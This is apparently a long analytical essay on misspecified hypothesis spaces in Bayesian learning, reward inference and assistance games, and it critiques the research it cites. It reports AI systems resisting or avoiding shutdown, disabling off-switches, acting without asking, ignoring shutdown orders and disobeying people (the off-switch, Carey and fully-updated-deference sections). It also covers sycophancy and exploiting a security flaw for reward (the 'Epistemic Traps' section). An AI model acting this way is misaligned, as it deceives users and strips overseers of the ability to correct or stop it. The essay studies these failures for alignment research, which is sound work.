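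The researchers averaged their results over 30 runs. Up to about 100 data points, the learner's squared error was around three times that of the best model. The posterior favoured models with far too many measurements, and the learner's predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered with much more data, but recovery took much longer when the researchers allowed 100 measurements instead of 50. In a control experiment where the space did contain the truth, with no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, the learner did very well, and adding the extra 50 measurements made practically no difference.

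Oddly, the damage comes from points that lie exactly on the correct line. This happens because a mixture of models can behave unlike any of its members. All the models predict something close to zero at an easy point, but the predictions of models with many measurements differ elsewhere. Averaging these models therefore gives a narrow range of predictions at the easy points and a wide range at the rest, which matches the uneven noise in the data better than any single model can. Bayes' rule favors whatever gives the data high probability, and the mixture does well by that standard even though its predictions of Y are poor.

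Contrary to folk wisdom, Bayesian learning under misspecification does not always find the best available model. The theorems behind that belief hold only under certain conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives examples in which a prior that covers the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis is not enough for the posterior to concentrate there. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that their learner would never recover with an unlimited number of measurements. They have not proved this for regression, although Grünwald and John Langford proved it in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

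The researchers say that they chose the data to cause trouble, and that whether real data have the same effect needs further study. One standard prior performed well until they increased the share of easy points. Giving the data less weight in each update fixed the failure. Their result is best taken as a counterexample, showing that a Bayesian learner may not use an excellent approximation within a reasonable time even when its hypothesis space contains one.

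### When the learner's actions produce its data

A learner that acts on its beliefs affects what it observes, so which hypothesis is closest to the truth may depend on its actions. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), by the economists Ignacio Esponda, Demian Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto, extends Berk's result to this case by weighting the divergence for each action by how often the learner takes it. A hypothesis's errors about actions the learner never takes therefore get no weight.

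Esponda and Pouzo had earlier, in 2016, defined the resting points of such a process. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief that is confined to the closest hypotheses, where "closest" refers to the data that this same action generates. In symbols, with Q(· | a) for the true distribution of outcomes after action a and Q_h(· | a) for the distribution under hypothesis h, the closest hypotheses are

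H(a) = the hypotheses h that minimise KL( Q(· | a) ‖ Q_h(· | a) )

and a is an equilibrium if it has the highest expected payoff under some belief confined to H(a). If every hypothesis is wrong about what the other actions would bring, the learner can settle on a bad action with no evidence against it.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are mistaken. In the paper's model, an assistant either agrees with a false statement or corrects it, and the user then approves or doesn't. The assistant's goal is approval. Its hypotheses differ only in the value of a parameter θ. Agreeing wins approval with probability θ, and correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. The space therefore contains no hypothesis in which users usually approve of both responses.

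Suppose an assistant assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of corrections with probability 1 − θ, when in fact they approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 90% of the time. If the assistant always agrees, it sees 60% approval and concludes that θ is 0.6. It infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, so it goes on agreeing. Its hypothesis has zero divergence from the data it has observed, so a test for misfit on that data would not detect the error. If the assistant always corrects, it sees 90% approval, concludes that θ is 0.1, and goes on correcting. Both habits are equilibria, and which one the assistant ends up with depends on where it starts.

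Occasional experiments may not help. If the assistant agrees a fraction p of the time, the closest hypothesis is

θ = p × 0.6 + (1 − p) × (1 − 0.9)

With one correction in every ten answers, θ is 0.55, so the posterior still favors agreement, even though users approved of nine out of ten corrections. The assistant would have to correct users in more than 20% of its answers before the posterior favored correction. The misfit would be visible in the data by then, but a learner confined to this hypothesis space can't act on it.

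If users approve of each answer less than half the time, the assistant keeps switching between them. Suppose approval is 30% for agreement and 40% for corrections. An assistant that agrees sees 30% approval, concludes that corrections would get 70%, and switches. It then sees 40% approval, concludes that agreement would get 60%, and switches back. Economists have known of cycles like this since a 1991 paper by Nyarko, which Jin discusses. Corrections are the more popular answer in this example, but that isn't enough for the assistant to settle on them. In the model of Xu and colleagues, correcting is the only behaviour that can persist if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time.

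The comparison is with an assistant that has an accurate model and corrects users whenever corrections are more popular. This makes misspecification look worse than it is, because the comparison assistant already knows both approval rates. An assistant that had to learn the two rates separately could also get stuck if it never tried correcting anyone. But a modest number of experiments would free it, while the assistant with one parameter might need a great many.

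### What "Epistemic Traps" tested

Xu and colleagues looked for these patterns in six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, a simulated user states a falsehood, such as that the earth is flat, and the model answers "AGREE" or "CORRECT". It then receives a satisfaction score of 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 depends on its answer. The researchers varied the two probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid and ran 50 rounds for each combination with each of ten random seeds. The prompt showed the latest ten rounds. They measured how often the model agreed in the last fifth of the rounds.

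The results broadly matched the theory. When corrections usually scored well and agreement didn't, the models almost never agreed with the falsehood, and in the reverse case they nearly always did. When both responses usually scored well, results varied widely between runs. When both usually scored badly, the models switched most often.

In a second experiment, models chose between reporting a security flaw for a certain 10 points and exploiting it for 100 points if undetected or −100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied that chance from 0 to 100% in eleven steps and gave the models one of three system prompts. Models with an "overconfident" prompt exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when they were certain to be caught. Models with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk.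 With a "conflicted" prompt, the rate was in between and fell as the risk rose. The two experiments comprised over 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions.

The paper concludes that sycophancy and deception in AI systems are stable results of misspecified models, and that better rewards alone can't be relied on to remove them. The experiments don't establish this. Sycophancy in deployed systems is thought to come from training, which changes a model's weights, but the models in these experiments kept the same weights and only reacted to the last ten rounds in their prompts. Xu and colleagues defend this method by citing theoretical work that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference, but even if that work is right, it doesn't show that training follows the same dynamics.

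The sycophancy results also have simpler explanations. The prompt told the models to maximise the score and to look at the history to see what gets rewarded, so agreeing was a way of following instructions. A player who repeats an answer after a 1 and switches after a 0 would also produce the same broad pattern across the grid, without any beliefs about users. The researchers recorded only the models' choices and did not measure their beliefs. Better tests would be to ask a model that had only ever agreed how often it expected corrections to be approved, or to train models on the different reward schemes and see what behaviour they settle on.

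In the security experiment, the prompts supplied the models' beliefs. The overconfident models were told that they put the risk of being caught below 10% and "rarely update this belief, even after failures". In the theory, a learner ignores failures because its space contains no hypothesis with a higher risk. These models could represent higher risks but were instructed to keep their estimates low. The experiment shows that they followed those instructions, but it provides little evidence about what a trained system can represent.

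Based on the mathematics, which doesn't depend on the experiments, the researchers propose building systems whose hypothesis space leaves out the beliefs that would justify harmful actions. For example, a system that couldn't estimate a low risk of being caught would behave safely in the security game whatever the true risk. But which beliefs are dangerous depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit were worth 2,000 points instead of 100, exploiting would be worthwhile at any risk below about 95%, and a system whose hypothesis space contained only risks of 90% or more might exploit the flaw.

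## Who writes down the possible reward functions

The assistant that kept agreeing with false statements had no hypothesis in which users also approve of corrections. A reward learner, which infers what a person wants, can be missing a hypothesis in the same way, and its designer can leave one out in three places.

They all appear in the standard Bayesian formula. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a version that covers demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. If a person picks option c from a set of options C, the posterior probability of a reward function r is

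P(r | c, C) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The fraction is the likelihood. It makes an option exponentially more likely the more reward it earns. The number β is the rationality parameter: a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best option.

The designer has to supply the features, which are the things a reward may depend on. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these features, and the learner infers the weights. The designer also has to supply the choice set C, which contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing among. The designer supplies the human model too, which in this formula is the exponential rule and a value or prior for β.

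### The road past the school

Suppose a person can drive to work by a fast, bumpy road that passes a school or by a slow, comfortable road that doesn't. They take the slow road ten days in a row to avoid the school. A robot watches them to learn how they like to be driven. Its designer gave it two features, speed and comfort, and two reward functions with equal priors. "Speed" gives the fast road one point and the slow road none, and "comfort" does the reverse.

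With β = 1, the probability of taking the slow road is e / (e + 1), or 0.73, under "comfort" and 0.27 under "speed". Each trip therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "comfort" by e (about 2.72). After ten trips the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Later the robot must choose between a comfortable road past another school and an equally fast but bumpy road that avoids it. It takes the comfortable road, and at those odds it would have little reason to ask first, or to defer if the person objected.

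Suppose the designer had included a third reward function, "avoid schools", which gives one point to any road without a school. It predicts the ten trips exactly as well as "comfort" does, so the two would end up equally probable. The robot would then be undecided at the new junction instead of nearly certain of the wrong answer.

More data might not help. If the person kept choosing bumpy roads over comfortable roads that were just as fast but passed schools, each choice would multiply the odds for "comfort" by about 0.54. After 17 choices the robot would favour "speed", which is also wrong.

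### Estimating whether any reward function fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried to let a robot detect when none of its reward functions explains what the person is doing. Their robot estimates β along with the feature weights. If the person cares about something the robot can represent, some set of weights makes their behaviour look nearly optimal, and a high β fits best. If they care about something else, their behaviour may look random under every set of weights, and a low β fits best. When β is zero, every option is equally likely under every reward function, so the robot's beliefs about the reward stay at the prior.

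The researchers tested this with a seven-joint robot arm. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's three features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights, with a high β, from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When participants instead had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the features did not include, the robot spread its belief over all the weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

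The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with one the robot had. From a different starting position, some demonstrations that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The road past the school is a case of this kind, because "comfort" predicts all ten trips. The more consistently the person takes the slow road, the higher the β that fits, so estimating β would make the robot more confident in its mistake.

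The robot also had trouble learning a preference that one of its features did cover, which was keeping the cup close to the table. People lowered the cup gradually, but the best path by the robot's measure lowered it to table height at once. A single demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the preference clearly.

In a separate user study, twelve other people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person had pushed much harder than necessary, the robot took this as a sign that they were trying to change something else, and learned less from the push. When the relevant feature was missing, this robot ended up significantly closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β. When the feature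 was present, the two did about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This is to be expected, since the method stops the robot from learning a false preference but cannot supply the missing one.

### Options the person never had

Suppose the fast road had been closed on all ten days. The person then had only one option, so the fraction in the formula is 1 under every reward function, and the robot should learn nothing from the person's choices. If the robot believes both roads were open, it still reaches odds of 22,000 to 1 for "comfort", and this time adding features won't help.

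Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

To find out which errors do the most damage, the researchers simulated people and robots on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their real choice set, and the robot interpreted that route as a choice from a different set. The true reward function was always in the robot's hypothesis space. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the real choice set. Reaching the goal was worth two points.

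| Robot's choice set compared with the person's | Best route open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. A few did serious damage, with regret reaching 24.7 points in the last row. The worst errors occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. In one example, the person has only two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains shorter routes with less lava, so it infers that the person likes both lava and long journeys, when in fact the person dislikes both.

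The figures in the first two rows are near zero because losses and gains cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the robot's set and the person's set turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is therefore zero if each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. This result is about an average over many errors, so it doesn't help a designer who always errs in the same direction. It also doesn't show how well the robot does in absolute terms, because regret here compares two robots, neither of which knows the true reward.

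The researchers suggest giving the robot a large choice set, since adding extra options did less harm than adding some and leaving out others. But in their own peanut example, the robot's set contains everything the shopper considered plus one more pack, and the robot still infers the opposite of the shopper's preference. Their argument that a larger set avoids the worst case holds only if the person had at least two options.

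### Small errors in the human model

Nobody has an exact model of how people decide, so it matters a lot whether a nearly correct one is good enough for inferring their rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the error in a human model by the KL divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. They proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

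The discouraging theorem covers problems in which actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. It shows that for any data and any human model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than 70% of the largest possible distance. If this person's reward function is of a certain kind, they have a special liking for the exact actions in the data, in a band so narrow that it hardly affects their behaviour overall. The recorded actions are then strong evidence for that kind of reward, but the learner misses this evidence because its model doesn't include the liking. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

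Their encouraging theorem says that, on average over data sets,

squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

so halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, under both the person's real behaviour and the model, with c measuring the curvature. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. Many simple biases seem to satisfy this, although the researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

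The limit can be too loose to be useful. Part of the analysis covers people who care less about the future than the model assumes. Their discount rate, the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay, is lower than the assumed rate. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed rate of 0.95 and a true rate of 0.9, the formula limits the divergence only to 100 nats, which rules out almost nothing.

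The experiments gave better results. On three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the researchers simulated people who underestimated chance, were impatient, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. The reward error grew gradually as the learner's model of the human diverged from the simulated person. The researchers then collected games from ten real players and trained a program to imitate them. As they moved the learner's human model from a near-perfect player towards the imitation, the reward error shrank, and they found no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. However, the unknown part of the reward was a single number in every experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. What people want from an AI system has many more dimensions, and an error could go unnoticed in any of them.

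*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) had found a case where a wrong assumption about the person did more harm. It simulated a person learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid and an algorithm inferring the person's reward function from 25 candidates, each with a prior of 4%. When the algorithm treated the person's behaviour as fixed, it still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts. Allowing for the person's learning mostly solved the problem, even when the algorithm had one detail of the learning process wrong. In one simulation, for example, the true reward reached a probability of at least 20% for most settings of that detail.

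People who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than experts. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana at random, with the same odds. An expert knows the buttons are equivalent, so their choice of button reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

### Which errors are tolerable

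Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the learner's model of the human are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. They counted an error as harmless if the inferred reward still correctly ranked all policies, which are rules for what to do in every state.

By this standard, the exponential model tolerates only a wrong value of β. A wrong β is harmless because doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, which doesn't change which policies are better. If only the best policy has to come out right, the exponential model tolerates much more error. It is then enough that the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best action most often. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error, even by this weaker standard.

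None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of what actions lead to. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even if these are nearly right, the inferred ranking of policies is not guaranteed to be nearly right. Skalse and Abate had supposed that it would be. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

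Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives 990 points for entering a corridor and takes away 1,000 for leaving it one step later. To someone with a discount rate of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so the two cancel. If a learner assumes this rate, adding these two rewards to any reward function doesn't change how well it fits. But if the person's real rate is 0.98, the loss counts as only 980, and each trip through the corridor is worth 10 points. If everything the person cares about is worth a point or two, corridor trips will outweigh it in the inferred reward. With a smaller error in the rate, larger rewards and losses would have the same effect.

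This seems to contradict the result of Hong and colleagues, in which a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect. The two results use different hypothesis spaces. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function, which excludes added rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows every reward function that can be defined on the states and actions. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because a reward function and its double are far apart but rank policies identically, while a very small reward function and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

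A designer could exclude the corridor payments or give them a low prior. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the space might avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the designer would then have to make sure the space still contained the true reward. A larger space is more likely to contain it, but also leaves room for strange reward functions that fit the data.

### Can simplicity supply the human model?

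A learner could infer the human model together with the reward function, instead of assuming the model, and prefer the simplest pair that fits the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this would fail even if the learner knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

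Many absurd pairs of a reward function and a way of choosing actions fit a person's behaviour perfectly. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave that way. In another, they want only to do exactly what they do, and they are perfectly rational about it. In a third, they want to avoid doing it and always make the worst possible choice. Each pair takes only a few lines of code to construct from a description of the behaviour. No pair that fits can be much simpler than that description, because the pair itself generates the behaviour, so the absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible.

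Every sensible pair also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as the original person plans well. The driver in the earlier example might like passing schools but be reliably bad at getting what they like. Describing this pair takes only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. The further claim that a sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from mistakes.

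One objection is that this shows only that the sensible pair is complicated, not that it is more complicated than the simplest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too. If brains work by something like planning towards goals, the sensible pair might be the shortest description of that behaviour, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. The objection is strong enough to leave the conjecture open.

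A second objection is that the argument would also discredit simplicity in physics. A preference for simple theories has served physicists well, even though an empty universe with a law that lists every event fits the evidence as well as the real laws do. The usual answer is that physicists mainly want predictions, so any theory that predicts correctly will do, while a robot needs to separate what people want from how they make mistakes. That answer is incomplete, because physicists also use laws to work out what would have happened in other circumstances.

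Neither objection rules out the mirror image, because it takes only a few more bits to describe than the sensible pair, however complicated that pair is. Those bits can still matter, because if each one halves the prior, ten of them make the mirror image about a thousand times less probable. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and in some languages the mirror image would be shorter than the sensible pair.

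Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about preferences or rationality that no observation of behaviour can supply. They note that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share such assumptions. Some of these assumptions could be weak. For example, assuming that people satisfy their own preferences better than they would by acting at random would rule out most explanations in which they act against those preferences, although other strange combinations of preferences and rationality would remain.

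### What learning from comparisons changed

Most of this work predates the widespread use of human feedback to train language models. In the usual method, a person sees two answers and picks the better one, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict the choice. The formula is the same, with two options in the choice set. If one answer earns d more reward than the other, its probability of being chosen is 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

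Asking a person to choose between two answers largely solves the problem of identifying the choice set (the options the person considered), because the developer decides which two answers the person sees. By contrast, a robot that watches a shopper has to guess what else the shopper considered.

Features have improved too, since the network learns them from examples and nobody has to list them. But a network can only use the information it receives. A reward model that receives only a question and an answer can't account for whether the advice later worked, and a network that receives only measurements of speed and comfort can't learn about schools, however large it is. Bobu and colleagues made the general point in 2020 that learned features can also miss what motivates a person. Developers can use a language model to propose goals that nobody listed, but its proposals may also have gaps.

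The model of how humans choose has changed least. Suppose evaluators can't spot a factual error and choose the answer containing it over the correct one 60% of the time because the wrong answer reads better. With β = 1, the formula implies that the wrong answer is worth ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, more than the correct one. More comparisons from the same evaluators would make that estimate more precise but not more accurate.

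Evaluators also change as they work. Giles and Chan mention people who at first misunderstand the instructions for ranking examples and improve with practice. In their simulations, treating a learner as fixed did the most damage in the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of training people before recording their choices.

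## Why a robot may stop deferring when the true reward is missing

A robot's wrong estimate of what a person wants does less harm if that person can still stop the robot. But a robot with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being stopped, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. One proposed remedy is to have the robot pursue the person's goal while unsure what it is. The person's decision to stop the robot then gives it useful information, so it has a reason to let them decide. How strong that reason is depends on which goals the robot considers possible.

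### The off-switch game

An assistance game models a person and a robot who share a reward function that only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a set of possible reward parameters in its definition of the game, and this set is the robot's hypothesis space. The robot learns about the reward from what the person does and chooses the actions it expects to produce the most reward.

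Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a one-round assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value, U, only the person knows. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the person, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead, earning U, or switches it off, earning 0.

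A rational person lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore earns max(U, 0), which is never less than U and never less than 0. Taking averages over the robot's beliefs, written E, gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without waiting. If acting looks better than switching off, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

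which is the expected loss that a veto would prevent.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the robot asks, she agrees with 60% probability, and the average value in those cases is 30, so asking has an expected value of 18.

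The argument assumes that the robot maximises expected reward, that the person knows U and never vetoes by mistake, and that asking does not reduce the reward. It also assumes a single round in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U. Even then, a robot that favours acting expects to do better by waiting only if it assigns some probability to the action being harmful. Realizability ensures that it does so when the action is in fact harmful, because the action's true value is in the hypothesis space.

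### A robot that has ruled out harm

Suppose the robot considers only U = 1 and U = 2, with equal probability, when the true value is −5. Acting has an expected value of 1.5, and so does waiting, because the robot is sure the person will agree. The robot will therefore act at once if waiting has any drawback. For example, if it suspects that the person vetoes by mistake 1% of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 1.485.

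If the robot waits anyway and the person presses the switch, the robot attributes the press to a mistake. That mistake is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the robot's posterior stays the same.

Suppose now that U = −5 has a prior of 1% and the other two values split the rest equally. Acting is then worth 1.435 and waiting about 1.47, even with the 1% error rate, so the robot waits. If the person then presses the switch, the probability of U = −5 rises to one half. The expected value of the action falls to −1.75, so the robot has a good reason to stay off.

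A robot may also skip asking even when its hypothesis space contains the truth. In a second version of the hotel example, the value ranges from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth shows that the robot will book without asking if it thinks the chance that Alice's answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a perfectly rational person. The person knows which operating system a computer runs, and the robot knows which system a piece of code suits. If the robot always asks before running the code, the pair can average at most 1 point. They average 1.75 if the robot runs code for the older system without asking and asks about code for the newer one.

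In these cases the robot's beliefs are right, so acting without permission benefits the person on average. That justification doesn't apply to a robot that has wrongly ruled out harm. In a discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the game's assumptions, one commenter similarly argues that an irrational person causes little trouble if the robot knows exactly how they err, but that a wrong model of the person or a wrong prior over values does.

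### Carey's sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes games in which a programming error can remove the true reward from the robot's hypothesis space. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In one game out of ten, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are greater than 1, so nothing the person says about the risky action can change the robot's choice.

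In 5% of games, the risky action is worth −50 points and the faulty robot takes it, which lowers the person's average score by 2.5 points per game. The person never earns more than 2 points in a game, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by continuing and ignores the order to shut down.

Carey tried several repairs. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives the person an average reward of 0.9. But if there is a way around the button, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too, so the person gets nothing. Another repair gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the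 robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward.

The negative averages depend on Carey's numbers. If one game in a hundred had a sign error, the average loss from the error would be only 0.25, and playing could be worthwhile. But whatever the numbers, uncertainty about the reward gives no protection against an error that all the robot's hypotheses share.

### How obedient should a robot be?

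A robot that always obeys will carry out people's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that infers a person's reward function from their orders and then does what it thinks best. The paper proves that, with a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, which it can do only by disobeying.

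Simulated robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct features, but still learned to do as well as possible in the end.

The robot follows an order only if some reward function in its hypothesis space makes that order the best option. Suppose there are two features, and three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Whatever weights the robot gives the features, the middle action is never the single best. If the person orders it because of something the features leave out, the robot treats the order as a mistake. With more features, more orders can be best under some set of weights, so the robot treats orders as mistakes less often.

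Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, it finds the reward function that makes that order most probable, and checks whether it would have followed the order if it were maximising that function. A robot with the right features nearly always would have. If the robot fails this check too often, it keeps obeying permanently; otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and about equally well when they weren't.

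Carey points out that a robot can pass this test with a badly wrong model. Suppose it represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will ignore shutdown orders from then on. The robot that drove past the school would pass too, because "comfort" made the slow road the best choice on all ten trips.

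### Fully updated deference

A robot that starts out unsure may not stay that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this defeats the whole approach. The argument, set out in *updated deference*, goes roughly like this:

1. A robot that is unsure which reward function is right may let people switch it off, because they know which one is right.
2. This gives it a reason to defer only if what people do carries information about the right function.
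3. The robot could instead stay on, collect that information and then pursue the right function itself.
4. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and acts as if it had one fixed reward function.
5. If that function isn't what people want, the robot will resist correction. If it foresees this stage, it will resist from the start.

Suppose a robot has three equally probable reward functions. Pursuing the right one earns 100 points and pursuing a wrong one earns nothing. If people switch the robot off, they will earn 60 points. Guessing earns about 33 points on average, so the robot would let people switch it off. But if it can learn which function is right by watching people, and watching loses it 5 points, it expects to earn 95 and stays on. If people want something that isn't among the three, all these estimates are wrong, but the robot still stays on.

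The third step needs an option that the off-switch game leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn and then decide. The robot must also expect to achieve more by staying on than people would without it. If people could earn 96 points on their own, the robot would let them switch it off. Designers could try to make the robot believe that it can't learn from people, but then it would also learn nothing from a person's wish to switch it off.

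The fourth step is sound, but acting on an average isn't necessarily reckless. If an action would be catastrophic under some of the remaining hypotheses, they lower its average value, as the 1% probability on U = −5 did.

Whether the fifth step is alarming depends on what the robot has learned. If the true reward is in the hypothesis space, the robot's model of human behavior is right, and the evidence rules out the alternatives, then the robot ends up knowing what people want, and its refusal to switch off does them little harm. If the true reward is missing, the robot stops deferring even though it is wrong, and it explains away the objections that could have alerted it to its mistake. The argument therefore shows that uncertainty about the reward doesn't remove the need for realizability, though it doesn't show that assistance games must fail.

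### Would a very broad prior help?

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes Russell's reply to Yudkowsky. The article's example is an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI asks what the colour is and then starts making the paperclips. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its prior ruled out everything else. He argued that it should start from a weak, broad prior, and act cautiously and ask permission while it learns.

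Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort, which may be long before it is certain. He expects the average reward function at that point to be far from what people value, for any prior anyone can now write down. Neither of them proved their case. Even a prior broad enough to include the truth also allows rival hypotheses that fit the same behaviour, such as the driver's mirror image, who likes passing schools.

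Russell also argued that a reward close to the true one would be good enough. If the prior excludes the true reward but includes one whose pursuit would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than on their own. That is true, but the posterior may settle on a reward function like "comfort", which predicts what people do but would not give them nearly as much if a robot pursued it.

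Russell's third reply was that staying on to observe is no problem if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI should be unsure whether people would allow it, and so should ask. This works only if the AI's hypothesis space includes reward functions under which staying on is harmful.

Recent work has made the hypothesis spaces much larger. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained assistants in a Minecraft-like game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had around ten or fewer reward parameters. But the designers still fixed the structure of those goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) let the set of goals change during a conversation.

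Faster learning could make a robot stop deferring sooner when the true reward is missing from its hypotheses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) solves assistance games exactly when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. A robot with the wrong hypotheses could then reach a wrong conclusion in one step and would have no further reason to ask.

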